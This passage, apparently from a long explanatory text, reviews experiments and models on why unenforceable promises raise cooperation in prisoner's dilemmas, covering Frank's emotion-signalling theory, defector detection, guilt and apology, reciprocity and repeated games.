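Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the theory in an experiment published in 1993. They put 99 students who did not know each other into groups of three, and each group talked for 30 minutes. The students knew that a prisoner's dilemma would follow and could make promises that nobody would enforce. A lone defector earned 3 dollars and two cooperators earned 2 dollars each, a quarter of the payoffs in Ann and Ben's game. After the talk, each student played with both of the others in the group and predicted their choices. The predictions were more accurate than chance.

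Bachi and colleagues, citing Frank's results, report that players predicted their partner's choice less accurately, and cooperated less, when they had only 10 minutes to talk. About 84% of players made the choice they expected their partner to make. This fits the idea that people act on what they see in each other, but players who have already decided to defect may also find it comforting to believe that their partner will defect too.

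The percentage of correct predictions can be misleading because it depends on how many people cooperate. If three quarters of players cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation will be right 75% of the time without being able to tell who will cooperate. In one experiment in *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016), players who already knew each other predicted correctly 70% of the time. This was no better than chance, which would have given about 75% based on how often the players cooperated and how often their partners expected them to.

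Sparks and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that they predict it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means that players can't tell cooperators from defectors. They calculated it for an experiment that Jeannette Brosig published in 2002, in which students talked in pairs for 10 minutes with several partners in turn. Brosig's payoffs had the same structure as Ann and Ben's, with equal steps between them. She had also reported that players predicted accurately, but she had not used all of the data or allowed for each player making several predictions. The table gives the results of the new analysis and of three new experiments by Sparks and colleagues.

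| Experiment | Players | Conversation before the game | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| First new experiment | 60 | Groups of three or four, 25 minutes | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Second new experiment | 84 | Groups of three, 30 minutes | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Third new experiment | 158 | Pairs or groups of three, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
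| All six studies combined | 702 | | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

The combined estimate also includes the 1993 experiment and a 2012 experiment by Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues. It leaves out players who said they would defect, because their partners always believed them.

An odds ratio of 2.19 means that people predict a stranger's cooperation only modestly well. If 70% of players cooperate and their partners expect 80% to do so, since players in these studies tended to expect too much cooperation, partners would expect cooperation from 84% of the cooperators and 71% of the defectors. They would be right 68% of the time, compared with 62% for random guesses that predicted cooperation equally often and 70% for always predicting cooperation. So people do pick up something about a stranger's intentions, but they fail to detect most defectors.

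The results also vary considerably between experiments. The experiment with no sign of accurate prediction had the largest groups, so each player had less time to study each partner. The most accurate predictions came from the experiment in which players knew that their partners would learn their choices. Without it, the combined odds ratio is 1.99. Players in that experiment had more reason to care about their reputation, although it isn't obvious why this would make their choices easier to predict.

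### What gives people away

If honest people had a recognisable manner, any conversation should reveal it. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, asked groups of three students to chat for 10 minutes without telling them that a game would follow. Each student then played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, again with a scaled-down version of Ann and Ben's payoffs. The students cooperated in 66% of their choices, but their predictions of each other's choices were no better than chance.

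Two other groups watched the conversations on video. Viewers who knew that they would be predicting choices did no better than chance. Viewers who did not know came close to doing better than chance, but were reliably accurate only about people of the opposite sex. Manson and colleagues also counted how often the students crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands or faces, four gestures that together had predicted selfish choices in an earlier study by David DeSteno and colleagues. Here the gestures predicted neither what the students did nor what others expected of them.

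Accurate prediction therefore seems to depend on talking about the game, or at least on knowing that it is coming. Manson and colleagues point out that this changes the task from spotting a defector to spotting a liar. A person planning to defect may have nothing to hide during small talk, but has to lie or dodge the question when a partner asks for a promise. This fits Frank's theory, in which the blush is a sign of lying, and the earlier finding that conversation about another topic doesn't raise cooperation.

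But the sign that someone can be trusted need not be emotional. A partner may notice, even from a transcript, that someone avoids making a promise, agrees too quickly or never mentions the other player's earnings. Bachi and colleagues also summarise research on a television game show which suggests that the circumstances of a promise matter. Players who volunteered a promise to share the prize were more likely to share it, but players who promised because the host had asked were not.

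Two findings point more directly to faces and bodies. Manson and colleagues report that strangers in the study by DeSteno and colleagues predicted each other's choices more accurately after talking face to face than after chatting online. In the study by Reed and colleagues, players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than players who showed contempt. It made no difference whether the smiles also involved the muscles around the eyes, though many psychologists consider such smiles harder to produce at will. Ordinary smiles are easy to fake, so they may have predicted cooperation because few players bothered to fake them.

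Jeannette Brosig, Joachim Weimann and Axel Ockenfels studied the effects of seeing and hearing separately in 2003, using a public goods game with groups of four. Some groups discussed the game around a table, some by video link and some by audio link. Others saw each other briefly but couldn't speak, and this did not raise their contributions. Groups that talked by video cooperated about as much as groups at a table, and both cooperated much more than groups with only audio. Seeing each other therefore seems to increase cooperation, but only when people can also discuss the game.

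In the chat room experiment by Bochet, Page and Putterman, anonymous typing raised cooperation nearly as much as talking face to face, which is a problem for the view that manner matters more than words. Typed messages can convey warmth or evasiveness, but not physical signs such as a blush. Recognising trustworthiness from face and voice may therefore add to the effect of talk without being necessary for it.

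### Guilt and apology after a broken promise

Frank's theory also assumes that people who break promises really feel bad about it, and that others respond to signs of the feeling. *Predictable and predictive emotions* reports a test in which 229 pairs at Chapman University in California played an anonymous trust game on computers. The second player first promised in writing to return a certain amount, filling in the figure themselves. The first player could then take 5 dollars, leaving the second with nothing, or give the second player 20 dollars to divide.

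Nearly all second players (95%) promised to return more than 5 dollars, and first players trusted 87% of those who did. About 19% of the trusted players then returned less than they had promised. Everyone rated how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions. The experimenters then announced an unexpected second game with the same partner and let second players write a message first.

Players who had broken their promise reported more guilt and shame, and less pride, than players who had kept it. The guiltier or more ashamed they felt, the more likely they were to apologise. Promise-breakers wrote 19 words on average, compared with 6 for promise-keepers. Among first players, frustration was the emotion that best predicted whether they would trust the same partner again, and taking account of whether the partner had written a message improved the prediction.

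The apologies therefore reflected real feelings. But guilt did not significantly predict how much second players returned in the second game. Shame was the only emotion that did, and only among those who had kept their first promise. Only about 36 trusted players had broken a promise, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it offers no evidence that an apology from someone who feels guilty is a safer basis for trust.

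### Can liars learn to imitate the signs?

Biologists call a visible trait that lets cooperators recognise each other a greenbeard, after an imaginary gene that gives people both a green beard and a tendency to help others who have one. Such a trait is vulnerable to cheats who grow the beard but don't help. If a defector could learn to look honest, he would earn 12 from each cooperator he deceived, compared with the 8 that cooperators earn from each other. Arthur Robson's 1990 "secret handshake" model illustrates the danger. Players who share a free signal cooperate with each other and spread through a population of defectors, but Bachi and colleagues note that in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma their success is only temporary.

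Frank replies that emotional displays are hard to fake. People don't blush on purpose and can't easily stop themselves. *Predictable and predictive emotions* cites research suggesting that emotional displays are mostly involuntary and that high levels of expressiveness are difficult to imitate. Manson and colleagues argue, however, that if defectors can fake these displays at some loss of fitness, natural selection will favour any mutation that reduces that loss.

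The reply is that selection also improves the ability to detect fakes. An arms race between better liars and more sceptical listeners could leave a population with frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation, much like Frank's mixture. But this balance isn't guaranteed. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* attributes to Frank the argument that people will invest more in scrutiny the more they lose to cheats, and adds that, by the same reasoning, cheats should invest more in deception the more they gain from it. In Ann and Ben's game, the incentives favour the liar, because a defector gains 8 by deceiving a cooperator, while Ann loses 4 by cooperating with a defector.

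The laboratory results let us check whether people detect defectors well enough for an honest disposition to be an advantage. Each player in Ann and Ben's game earns 4, plus 8 if the other player cooperates, minus 4 if they cooperate themselves. Suppose that nearly everyone is willing to cooperate, but only with partners who seem trustworthy, and that 84% of cooperators and 71% of defectors seem so, as in the example above. A cooperator then earns an average of 4 + 8 × 0.84 − 4 × 0.84 = 7.36 and a defector earns 4 + 8 × 0.71 = 9.68, so defectors would spread.

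For cooperators to earn more than defectors, they would have to seem trustworthy more than twice as often, and the ratio would have to be higher still if defectors were common. Even the best result from Sparks and colleagues, an odds ratio of 4.00, would mean that cooperators seem trustworthy about 87% of the time and defectors about 63%. The accuracy measured in experiments is real, but far too low to sustain honest dispositions among strangers who play this game once.

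Supporters of Frank's view could answer that people outside the laboratory choose their partners and know them for longer than half an hour. The evidence on acquaintances is limited and mixed. Acquaintances in Brosig's experiment predicted each other's choices perfectly, but there were few of them, and those in the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance.

### Could guilt evolve?

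A disposition to feel guilt might also have evolved in lasting relationships and then influenced people's behaviour in one-shot games. O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, describes how guilt can benefit the person who feels it. It can keep people from acts that others would retaliate against or punish, hold them to a risky joint project, and make their apologies believable after a lapse. Frank's idea matters most for apologies, because a person who could fake remorse could cheat, apologise and cheat again. O'Connor points out that guilt, unlike joy, fear or anger, has no characteristic facial expression or posture, so people can fake it to some extent.

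Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, modelled a population whose members play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and occasionally defect by mistake. Guilt-prone players cooperate until their partner defects, apologise for their own mistakes, and forgive partners who apologise. Fakers always defect and apologise, but their apologies only sometimes convince others. Apologising may also require a sacrifice, such as making a gift or accepting punishment.

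Suppose that Ann and Ben play 20 rounds on average. Two guilt-prone players earn about 8 a round, or 160 in total, if we ignore their rare mistakes. A faker whose apologies always worked would earn 12 a round, minus whatever they lost by apologising, so they would come out ahead unless they lost more than 4 per apology. But in a long relationship, occasional detection is enough to make faking unprofitable. If each fake apology has a one in ten chance of failing, after which the partner always defects, the faker's average total falls to about 135, even if they lose nothing by apologising.

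In Rosenstock and O'Connor's simulations, costly apologies helped guilt evolve only when guilt was easy to fake. When 95% of fake apologies succeeded, guilt evolved most often at an apology cost equivalent to 1.60 dollars in Ann and Ben's game. When 90% succeeded, it evolved most often at 0.80 dollars. At lower success rates, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because honest players paid it without needing to prove anything. Guilt could persist once it was common, but it could not always become common, because unconditional defection remained stable in every version.

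These models require repeated play. They can explain why people have a conscience, and why it is partly visible, but they don't imply that having one is an advantage in a one-shot game. An experiment with strangers may evoke emotional habits that suit lasting relationships. Sparks and colleagues similarly suggest that students who have just talked for several minutes may not fully believe that their choices will have no later consequences, even if the experimenter promises this.

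### Free signals among strangers and neighbours

Two recent models show what happens when anyone can send a signal without losing any payoff. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025), players can announce that they will cooperate before they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Unconditional cooperators make the announcement and cooperate, and unconditional defectors say nothing and defect. Conditional cooperators make the announcement but cooperate only with others who make it too. Strategic defectors make it but always defect. The model subtracts a small amount from the payoffs of conditional cooperators and strategic defectors for the effort of thinking. Players tend to copy others who earn more.

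When everyone could meet everyone else, cooperation survived only if players gave little weight to earnings when choosing whom to copy. Otherwise, strategic defectors took over if thinking did not reduce earnings, and silent defectors took over if it did. Frank's critics predict this outcome for a signal that is easy to imitate.

The outcome changed when Song and colleagues placed 40,000 players on a grid where each interacted only with four neighbours. Cooperators could then form clusters and interact mostly with each other. An intermediate cost of thinking helped cooperation because it drove out the strategic defectors who made announcements worthless. Conditional cooperators could then hold back the silent defectors, and unconditional cooperators survived alongside them. If this cost was too high, the conditional cooperators disappeared as well.

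*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model but includes all eight possible strategies, each specifying whether to announce or stay silent, how to respond to a partner's announcement and how to respond to a partner's silence. Defectors still won when everyone could meet everyone else, but on the grid high cooperation survived in a wider range of games. One of the added types stays silent, defects against players who announce cooperation and cooperates with those who don't. It can exploit unconditional cooperators, but silent defectors exploit it. Conditional cooperators then displace the silent defectors, and unconditional cooperators displace the conditional ones because they avoid the payoff deduction for thinking. This cycle keeps any one type from taking over.

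The larger model produced high cooperation only in mild dilemmas, where the gain from defecting was at most about 0.3 times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In Ann and Ben's game the two gains are equal. To meet this condition, a lone defector would have to earn no more than 9.20 instead of 12, and a lone cooperator at least 2.80 instead of 0.

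## The reciprocity explanation: cooperating if the other will

Many people want to cooperate with someone who cooperates and defect against someone who defects. Economists call them conditional cooperators. Under the reciprocity explanation, two such people may fail to cooperate because each fears that the other will defect, and a promise reduces that fear.

Reciprocity could explain the receivers' cooperation in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, which is hard to attribute to guilt or word-keeping. The other player's promise gives a conditional cooperator a reason to cooperate even if she has promised nothing herself and does not care what the other player expects of her.

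### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Suppose that cooperating with a cooperator is worth an extra 8 to Ann, on top of the 8 dollars she earns, and that the same is true of Ben. Their utilities are then these:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 16, 16 | 0, 12 |
| **Ann defects** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

If Ann thinks that Ben will cooperate with probability *p*, she expects a utility of 16*p* from cooperating and 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* + 4, from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *p* is one half or more. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma in dollars, but it is a stag hunt in utilities.

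The larger the extra value, the less confidence a player needs. If it is *r* instead of 8, Ann cooperates when *p* is at least 4/*r*.

| Extra value of mutual cooperation (*r*) | How likely Ben must be to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | Ann always defects |
| 5 | 80% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 16 | 25% |

A promise that raises Ann's estimate of the chance that Ben will cooperate from 30% to 80% changes her choice if her *r* is between 5 and about 13. With a lower *r* she defects despite the promise, and with a higher one she would have cooperated without it.

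Plain altruism would not produce this pattern. Cooperating costs Ann 4 dollars and gives Ben 8, whatever Ben does. If she cared about his earnings for their own sake enough to cooperate with a cooperator, she would also cooperate with a defector, so his promise would make no difference to her. For the promise to matter, her concern for Ben must depend on how he treats her.

### Rabin's model of kindness

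Rabin (1993) modeled this idea in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. In his model, people will give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, but less readily as the sacrifice grows.

Rabin measures Ann's kindness to Ben by comparing what she gives him with an equitable payoff. This is the midpoint between the most and the least that she could give him, leaving out any outcome that another would improve for one player without harming the other. The formula is

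*kindness = (what Ben gets − his equitable payoff) ÷ (the most he could get − the least he could get)*

If Ben cooperates, Ann can give him 8 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so his equitable payoff is 4. Her kindness is (8 − 4)/8, or one half, if she cooperates and minus one half if she defects. If Ben defects, she can give him 12 or 4, and the two kindness values are the same as before. Ben's kindness to Ann is calculated the same way.

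Ann's utility is then

*her money + w × Ben's kindness × (1 + her kindness)*

The weight *w* measures how much Ann cares about reciprocity compared with money. (Rabin fixes the weight at 1 and varies the size of the payoffs instead, which is equivalent.) Ann's utility rises with her own kindness when Ben is kind and falls with it when he is unkind.

If both cooperate and both expect it, Ann's utility is 8 + 0.75*w*. Defecting would give her 12 + 0.25*w*, so she cooperates if *w* is at least 8. If every payoff were ten times larger, *w* would have to be at least 80, so in this model large stakes make cooperation harder. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for any *w*, because each player then sees the other as unkind and doesn't want to give up money for them.

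Rabin's model assumes that the players know what to expect of each other. If Ann is unsure and thinks Ben will cooperate with probability *p*, his expected kindness is *p* − 0.5. Cooperating instead of defecting raises her kindness by 1, which is worth *w*(*p* − 0.5) to her, and costs her 4 dollars. She cooperates when *p* is at least 0.5 + 4/*w*. With *w* = 16, she needs to be at least 75% sure that Ben will cooperate. However strongly she feels about reciprocity, she never cooperates with someone she thinks is more likely to defect than to cooperate, because she expects unkindness from him. In the simpler version with an extra value for mutual cooperation, a strong enough wish to reciprocate could lead her to cooperate even then.

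Intentions matter in Rabin's model. If the second player has no choice but to cooperate, the first player defects, because people are not grateful to someone for doing what they had to do. This gives an unenforceable promise an advantage over a contract. If a court could force Ben to cooperate, his cooperation would no longer be a kindness, and Ann would have no wish to return it. Because he is free to break his promise, she can see it as kind when he keeps it.

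### A selfish player makes the same promise

Reciprocity explains why Ann would want to know what Ben intends, but not why she should believe what he tells her, since he would also gain from being believed if he planned to defect.

Suppose some people are conditional cooperators with an extra value of 8 and the rest are selfish. Let *P* be the probability that Ben cooperates after hearing a particular message from Ann. If Ann is selfish, she expects 4 + 8*P*. If she is a conditional cooperator, she expects the larger of 16*P* and 4 + 8*P*. Both kinds of people expect more as *P* rises, so both choose the message that makes Ben most likely to cooperate. If "I promise to cooperate" worked better than silence, everyone would say it, and Ben would learn nothing about which kind of person Ann is. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, a conditional cooperator's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling.

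In a footnote, Rabin mentions a related weakness of his model, which he credits to the economist Lones Smith. In the model, a player who is being mean is happier the nicer the other player is, even leaving money aside. Rabin thinks such a person would more likely feel guilty. Without guilt or a similar feeling, nothing in the model discourages Ann from making a false promise.

Talk could still help if there are enough conditional cooperators. Suppose they make up 60% of the population and each needs to be at least 50% sure that the other player will cooperate. Then each does best to cooperate if the other conditional cooperators do, since the chance of meeting a cooperator is 60%, and to defect if they all defect. An exchange of promises could move them from defecting to cooperating, as in a stag hunt, even though the selfish 40% make the same promises. But if conditional cooperators make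 up only 40%, no exchange of promises can make them confident enough, because they know that the other 60% will defect.

A small number of people who dislike breaking their word can change this. Suppose 40% of players are conditional cooperators, 40% are selfish, and 20% are selfish except that breaking a promise feels as bad to them as losing 5 dollars. Everyone regards a promise as binding only if the other player has made one too.

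| Type of player | Share | Without promises | After both promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 40% | Defect | Cooperate |
| People who keep their word | 20% | Defect | Cooperate |
| Selfish people | 40% | Defect | Defect |
| **Cooperation rate** | | **0%** | **60%** |

Without promises, at most 40% of people could be willing to cooperate, which is too few for the conditional cooperators to do so. After promises, the 20% who keep their word will cooperate, so the conditional cooperators can expect 60% cooperation and will cooperate too. Everybody promises, because a player who stays silent earns only 4, so Ben can't tell from Ann's promise what type of person she is. But he has more reason to cooperate than before, because promising makes some people in her position cooperate who otherwise wouldn't.

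In this example, one person in five keeps their word, and cooperation rises by 60 percentage points. Reciprocity may therefore matter most by multiplying the effect of another motive. A visible sign of honesty, as in Frank's theory, could have the same role as a dislike of breaking promises if it let conditional cooperators tell whom to trust.

### How common conditional cooperators are

The worked examples depend heavily on the share of conditional cooperators, which is hard to measure from ordinary choices because a person who defects may be selfish or may only expect the other to defect. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, solved this problem by asking people what they would do in response to every possible level of cooperation.

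The 44 participants were students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics. They played a public goods game once in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. The students first made an ordinary contribution. They then filled in a table with 21 entries, showing how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens. Afterwards, the experimenters rolled a die to pick one member of each group, whose contribution was taken from the table, while the other three members' ordinary contributions counted. Each entry in the table could therefore affect real earnings, and a selfish student should have entered zero every time.

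Thirteen of the 44 students (30%) gave nothing, however much the others gave. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 14% matched the others up to about half of the tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The last three students followed other patterns.

Most conditional cooperators were not fully reciprocal. Only four of the 22 matched the others' average exactly, and 12% of the entries in the group's tables were above what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a bias in the students' own favour, and suggest that it explains why contributions usually decline when people play repeatedly. If each person gives slightly less than the others did, contributions shrink from round to round even among people who want to reciprocate.

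The design shows what people prefer when they know what the others have done. It removes the risk of exploitation, which players in a prisoner's dilemma face because they choose at the same time. A student who would match a known contribution of 10 tokens might give nothing if she were only 50% sure of it. The share of people who cooperate in response to a promise should therefore be lower than the share of conditional cooperators, unless talk also affects people in other ways. The estimate that 50% of people are conditional cooperators is also quite uncertain, because it comes from 44 students at one university.

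### What conversation does to beliefs

If promises work through reciprocity, talk should make players expect more cooperation, and players who expect it should cooperate more. Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024) measured both expectations and cooperation in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?* At the University of Potsdam, 144 people played an anonymous prisoner's dilemma once without communication and once, with a new partner, after a five-minute online chat. Two cooperators would earn 12.50 euros each, and two defectors 5 euros each. If only one player defected, the defector would earn 20 euros and the cooperator 2.50. The experimenters paid everyone for one randomly chosen decision or guess, and nobody learned their results until the end.

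The players reported three times whether they expected their partner to cooperate and how sure they were, on a scale from a blind guess to absolute certainty.

| | Without communication | Just before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who expected cooperation | 56% | 76% | 86% |
| Average certainty | 70% | 77% | 89% |
| Players who cooperated | 44% | | 64% |

Much of the change in beliefs happened before the chat began. The share of players who expected cooperation rose by 20 percentage points when they learned that they would be able to chat, and cooperation also rose by 20 points. People seem to know that talking helps. During the chat, 21 players switched from expecting defection to expecting cooperation, and 7 switched the other way.

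Bruttel and Petrishcheva's regressions imply that, without communication, 65% of the players who expected their partner to cooperate (optimists) cooperated, compared with 16% of those who expected defection (pessimists). After the chat, the figures were 73% and 10%. Reciprocity predicts this gap, whereas selfish players would defect whatever they expected. If the chat had changed only the number of optimists, and not how either group behaved, cooperation would have risen from 44% to nearly 59%. The change in beliefs could therefore account for about 15 points of the 20-point rise in cooperation. Optimists also became more likely to cooperate, which could reflect guilt, word-keeping or a greater liking for the partner.

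This calculation assumes that beliefs lead to choices, but choices may also shape beliefs through the false consensus effect. The chat also always took place in the second game, so some of the change may come from having played before. Bruttel and Petrishcheva used this order because chatting in the first game would probably have influenced how people played without chat afterwards.

The chats fit the reciprocity explanation well. Partners became or remained optimistic when a player wrote that "both" should choose the cooperative option and confirmed it with "yes". They lost their optimism when a player also wrote a good deal about the other option, or replied "ok" or "alright". A listener may notice that these replies fall short of a promise.

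After players had made their choices, Bruttel and Petrishcheva asked them how likely their partner was to have cooperated. The average answer was 79%, but only 64% had cooperated. Conversation can therefore make conditional cooperators too trusting, which lets partners who talk cooperatively but defect exploit them.

### Confidence in a belief

Bruttel and Petrishcheva asked whether communication makes players' beliefs more precise as well as more optimistic. Among players who expected cooperation after chatting, those who were surer were more likely to cooperate. Without communication, certainty made no significant difference among players who expected cooperation, but among those who expected defection, the surer ones cooperated less.

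Certainty and optimism are hard to separate when only two outcomes are possible, because a player who is almost sure that the partner will cooperate is also giving cooperation a high probability. The experiment's payment rule likewise combined the two answers into a single number between certain defection and certain cooperation. Bruttel and Petrishcheva checked this number against the players' direct estimates. It averaged 83%, compared with 79% for the direct estimates, and they regard the 4-point difference as the least that greater precision contributed. The difference could equally come from asking the question in two different ways, or from asking it before the choice and again afterwards.

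Two players may both put the chance that their partner will cooperate at 70%, even though one knows the partner well and the other is guessing. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) predicts that if two people are equally altruistic and hold the same belief about a partner's generosity, the one who is more confident in that belief will cooperate more often. The paper proposes testing this by measuring people's altruism separately and asking them for a range around each estimate. If the prediction is right, a promise could increase cooperation by making the listener more confident in an existing belief, without making them more optimistic.

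Talk may also affect how much a person wants to reciprocate. The experiments in *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* linked the effect of messages about the task to norms of trust and fairness. A norm of trust would raise *p*, Ann's estimate that Ben will cooperate, and a norm of fairness would raise *r*, the value she places on cooperating with him. Both would make her more likely to cooperate. A rise in *r* could explain why optimists in Potsdam cooperated more often after the chat than before it, but an experiment that measures only expectations would miss it.

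### Pessimism about strangers

Promises can increase cooperation most when people start out too pessimistic about whether others will cooperate. *Homo cooperans* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2026), a survey experiment published in Science, suggests that such pessimism is common. As part of the Gallup World Poll, people in 125 countries chose between taking 100 US dollars and taking 70, knowing that another person from their country faced the same choice. If both took 70, the researchers would donate 400 dollars to fight global warming. The choice was hypothetical in some countries; elsewhere, respondents knew it would be real for a randomly selected few.

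The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others' willingness to cooperate* (2026) reports that 69% of people worldwide cooperated by taking the smaller amount, while people on average expected only 47% of others to do so. In 124 of the 125 countries, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens would cooperate. In Germany, 86% cooperated, and the average guess was 47.6%. People who expected more cooperation were much more likely to cooperate, though this link was much stronger in Finland than in Egypt.

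Before the respondents chose, Andre and colleagues also told a random half of them that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem. This raised both their expectations and their cooperation. Random assignment makes the result better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation between beliefs and choices. But the information may also have made fighting climate change seem more important, so expectations may not explain the whole increase.

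Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a person who takes the 100 dollars in this game earns the same whatever the other person does. They cannot exploit a cooperator, so they would have no selfish reason to make a false promise. Expectations can also affect cooperation without any wish to reciprocate. Suppose that a respondent values the 400-dollar donation at *v* dollars and thinks that the other person will cooperate with probability *p*. Taking the smaller amount costs her 30 dollars and is worthwhile if *pv* is at least 30. If she thinks that 47% of others cooperate, *v* must be at least 64 dollars, but if she thinks that 69% do, about 43 dollars is enough. Anyone who cares about the climate therefore has a reason to cooperate only if the other person is likely to.

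The study therefore shows that people can be too pessimistic about strangers, but it provides less evidence about how pessimistic they are when a stranger could take advantage of them. The players in Potsdam were not especially pessimistic. Before they could communicate, 56% expected their partner to cooperate, and 44% cooperated. If people who can't talk already expect about as much cooperation as they get, a promise has to change how people behave as well as correct a misunderstanding.

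### Reciprocity without a taste for it

Even selfish players can keep cooperating if they are likely enough to meet again and both plan to cooperate until someone defects. Promises may then help as they do in a stag hunt, by giving each player confidence that the other is following this plan rather than planning to defect from the start.

Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, works out how much confidence they need. Suppose Ann thinks Ben will follow the plan with probability *p* and will otherwise always defect. If she follows the plan and he defects, she earns 0 in the first round instead of 4, and both defect from then on. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, following the plan is at least as good as always defecting if the probability of another round is at least 1/(1 + *p*). The table gives this minimum probability, and what it would be if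 a lone cooperator lost 4 dollars.

| How sure Ann is that Ben will follow the plan | Lone cooperator earns 0 | Lone cooperator loses 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In Andres's account, players who can't talk are about as unsure of each other as in the first row. Talk moves them towards the second, which makes cooperation worthwhile in shorter relationships but leaves some risk. If talk removed all doubt, as in the third row, a cooperator's loss against a defector would no longer matter. Andres varied this loss in laboratory games with a three-in-four chance of another round. Overall, players cooperated more with talk than without, but the size of the loss affected cooperation even when they could talk, so talk had reduced their doubts without removing them.

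Andres also describes an experiment by Boczoń and colleagues in which the benefit of talk faded once the chance of another round was so low that defection was the only equilibrium. This fits the idea that messages help players settle on cooperation mainly when cooperating is in their interest.

### When talk makes matters worse

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, varied the reward for cooperating and found the same dependence on self-interest. At the University of Nottingham, 312 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a seven-in-eight chance of another round. In every round, the computer had a one-in-eight chance of reversing a player's choice, so a partner who seemed to defect might have meant to cooperate. In half the sessions, players could send the message "I chose A" or "I chose B" along with each choice, which the partner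 couldn't check. These messages were claims about a choice already made, so they worked less like promises than like explanations or excuses.

The high-reward version used Ann and Ben's payoffs in different units. The low-reward version corresponds to a table in which two cooperators earn 6 each and a lone defector earns 10.

| | First-round cooperation, no messages | First-round cooperation, messages | All rounds, no messages | All rounds, messages |
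|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 47% | 60% | 33% | 44% |
| Low reward | 39% | 28% | 25% | 21% |

With the high reward, messages raised cooperation significantly. With the low reward, they seem to have lowered it, but the decrease was only marginally significant in the first round and not significant across all rounds. The abstract of the published article, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), states more firmly that communication reduces overall cooperation when the reward is low.

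Messages matched the sender's choice 78% of the time with the high reward and 68% with the low one. Nearly all lies came from players who had defected and claimed to have cooperated, and more than 90% of players lied at least once. When a partner defected but claimed to have meant to cooperate, 33% of players with the high reward cooperated in the next round and reported it truthfully, compared with 14% of those with the low reward. The greater suspicion in the low-reward game was reasonable because more players there had a reason to invent an excuse. The computer had reversed the sender's choice in only 8% of such claims, compared with 24% in the high-reward game.

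*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2011) reports a similar test with promises that people made before choosing. At Purdue University, 180 students played in groups of four strangers. In each round, the computer paired them at random within the group, and there was a 95% chance of another round. The players could see how often the group had cooperated but not who had done what. Two cooperators earned 25 points each and two defectors 10 each, while a lone defector earned 30 and the cooperator 5. Full cooperation was an equilibrium because the whole group could respond to a defection by defecting.

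In one version, players could announce to the group before every round that they would cooperate, would defect, or were not sure. Players who announced cooperation cooperated 64% of the time, compared with 45% of those who said they were unsure. Listeners behaved like conditional cooperators, and cooperated in 71% of choices after seeing three cooperative announcements and in 48% of their other choices. But overall cooperation was no higher than in groups that could not communicate. When few players announced that they would cooperate, the rest took this as a bad sign and cooperated less than silent groups did.

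False announcements also made true ones less useful. Camera and colleagues found that among players who had announced cooperation and seen everyone else do the same, 42% defected immediately afterwards at least once. When players could revise their announcements three times after seeing the others', the share was 28%, but cooperation still did not rise significantly.

Camera and colleagues then let players pay to have announcements enforced. An announcement now lasted four rounds, and in any round a player could pay 1 point to have the computer check everyone and deduct 10 points from anyone whose choice differed from their announcement. Players who had announced cooperation now cooperated 89% of the time. But all four members of a group cooperated together less often than in any other version, including the one without communication.

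The checks protected defectors as well as cooperators. A player who had said "not sure" could defect freely and pay 1 point to punish any cooperator who stopped cooperating. Against a cooperator, this earned 29 points instead of the 25 from mutual cooperation. Defectors who had made no commitment made 46% of all checks. Players responded by making fewer promises to cooperate, which fell from 61% to 32% of announcements.

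Reciprocity helps explain why a stronger promise worked worse. A conditional cooperator wants to cooperate with cooperators and to stop when someone defects. The binding announcement prevented her from stopping for four rounds, so she could not respond if someone who had not made one defected. An announcement that bound her only if the others also committed themselves would have suited her better.

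Groups that could type whatever they liked for two minutes every four rounds all cooperated in the first round, and their average cooperation rate was more than 30 percentage points higher than in any other version. Every group discussed a plan for cooperating, but only 40% discussed how to punish a defector, so the players did not need explicit threats to cooperate. The effect is large, but the evidence is limited because all of these groups came from a single session with 20 people.

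## Do people keep promises for the other's expectations or for the promise itself?

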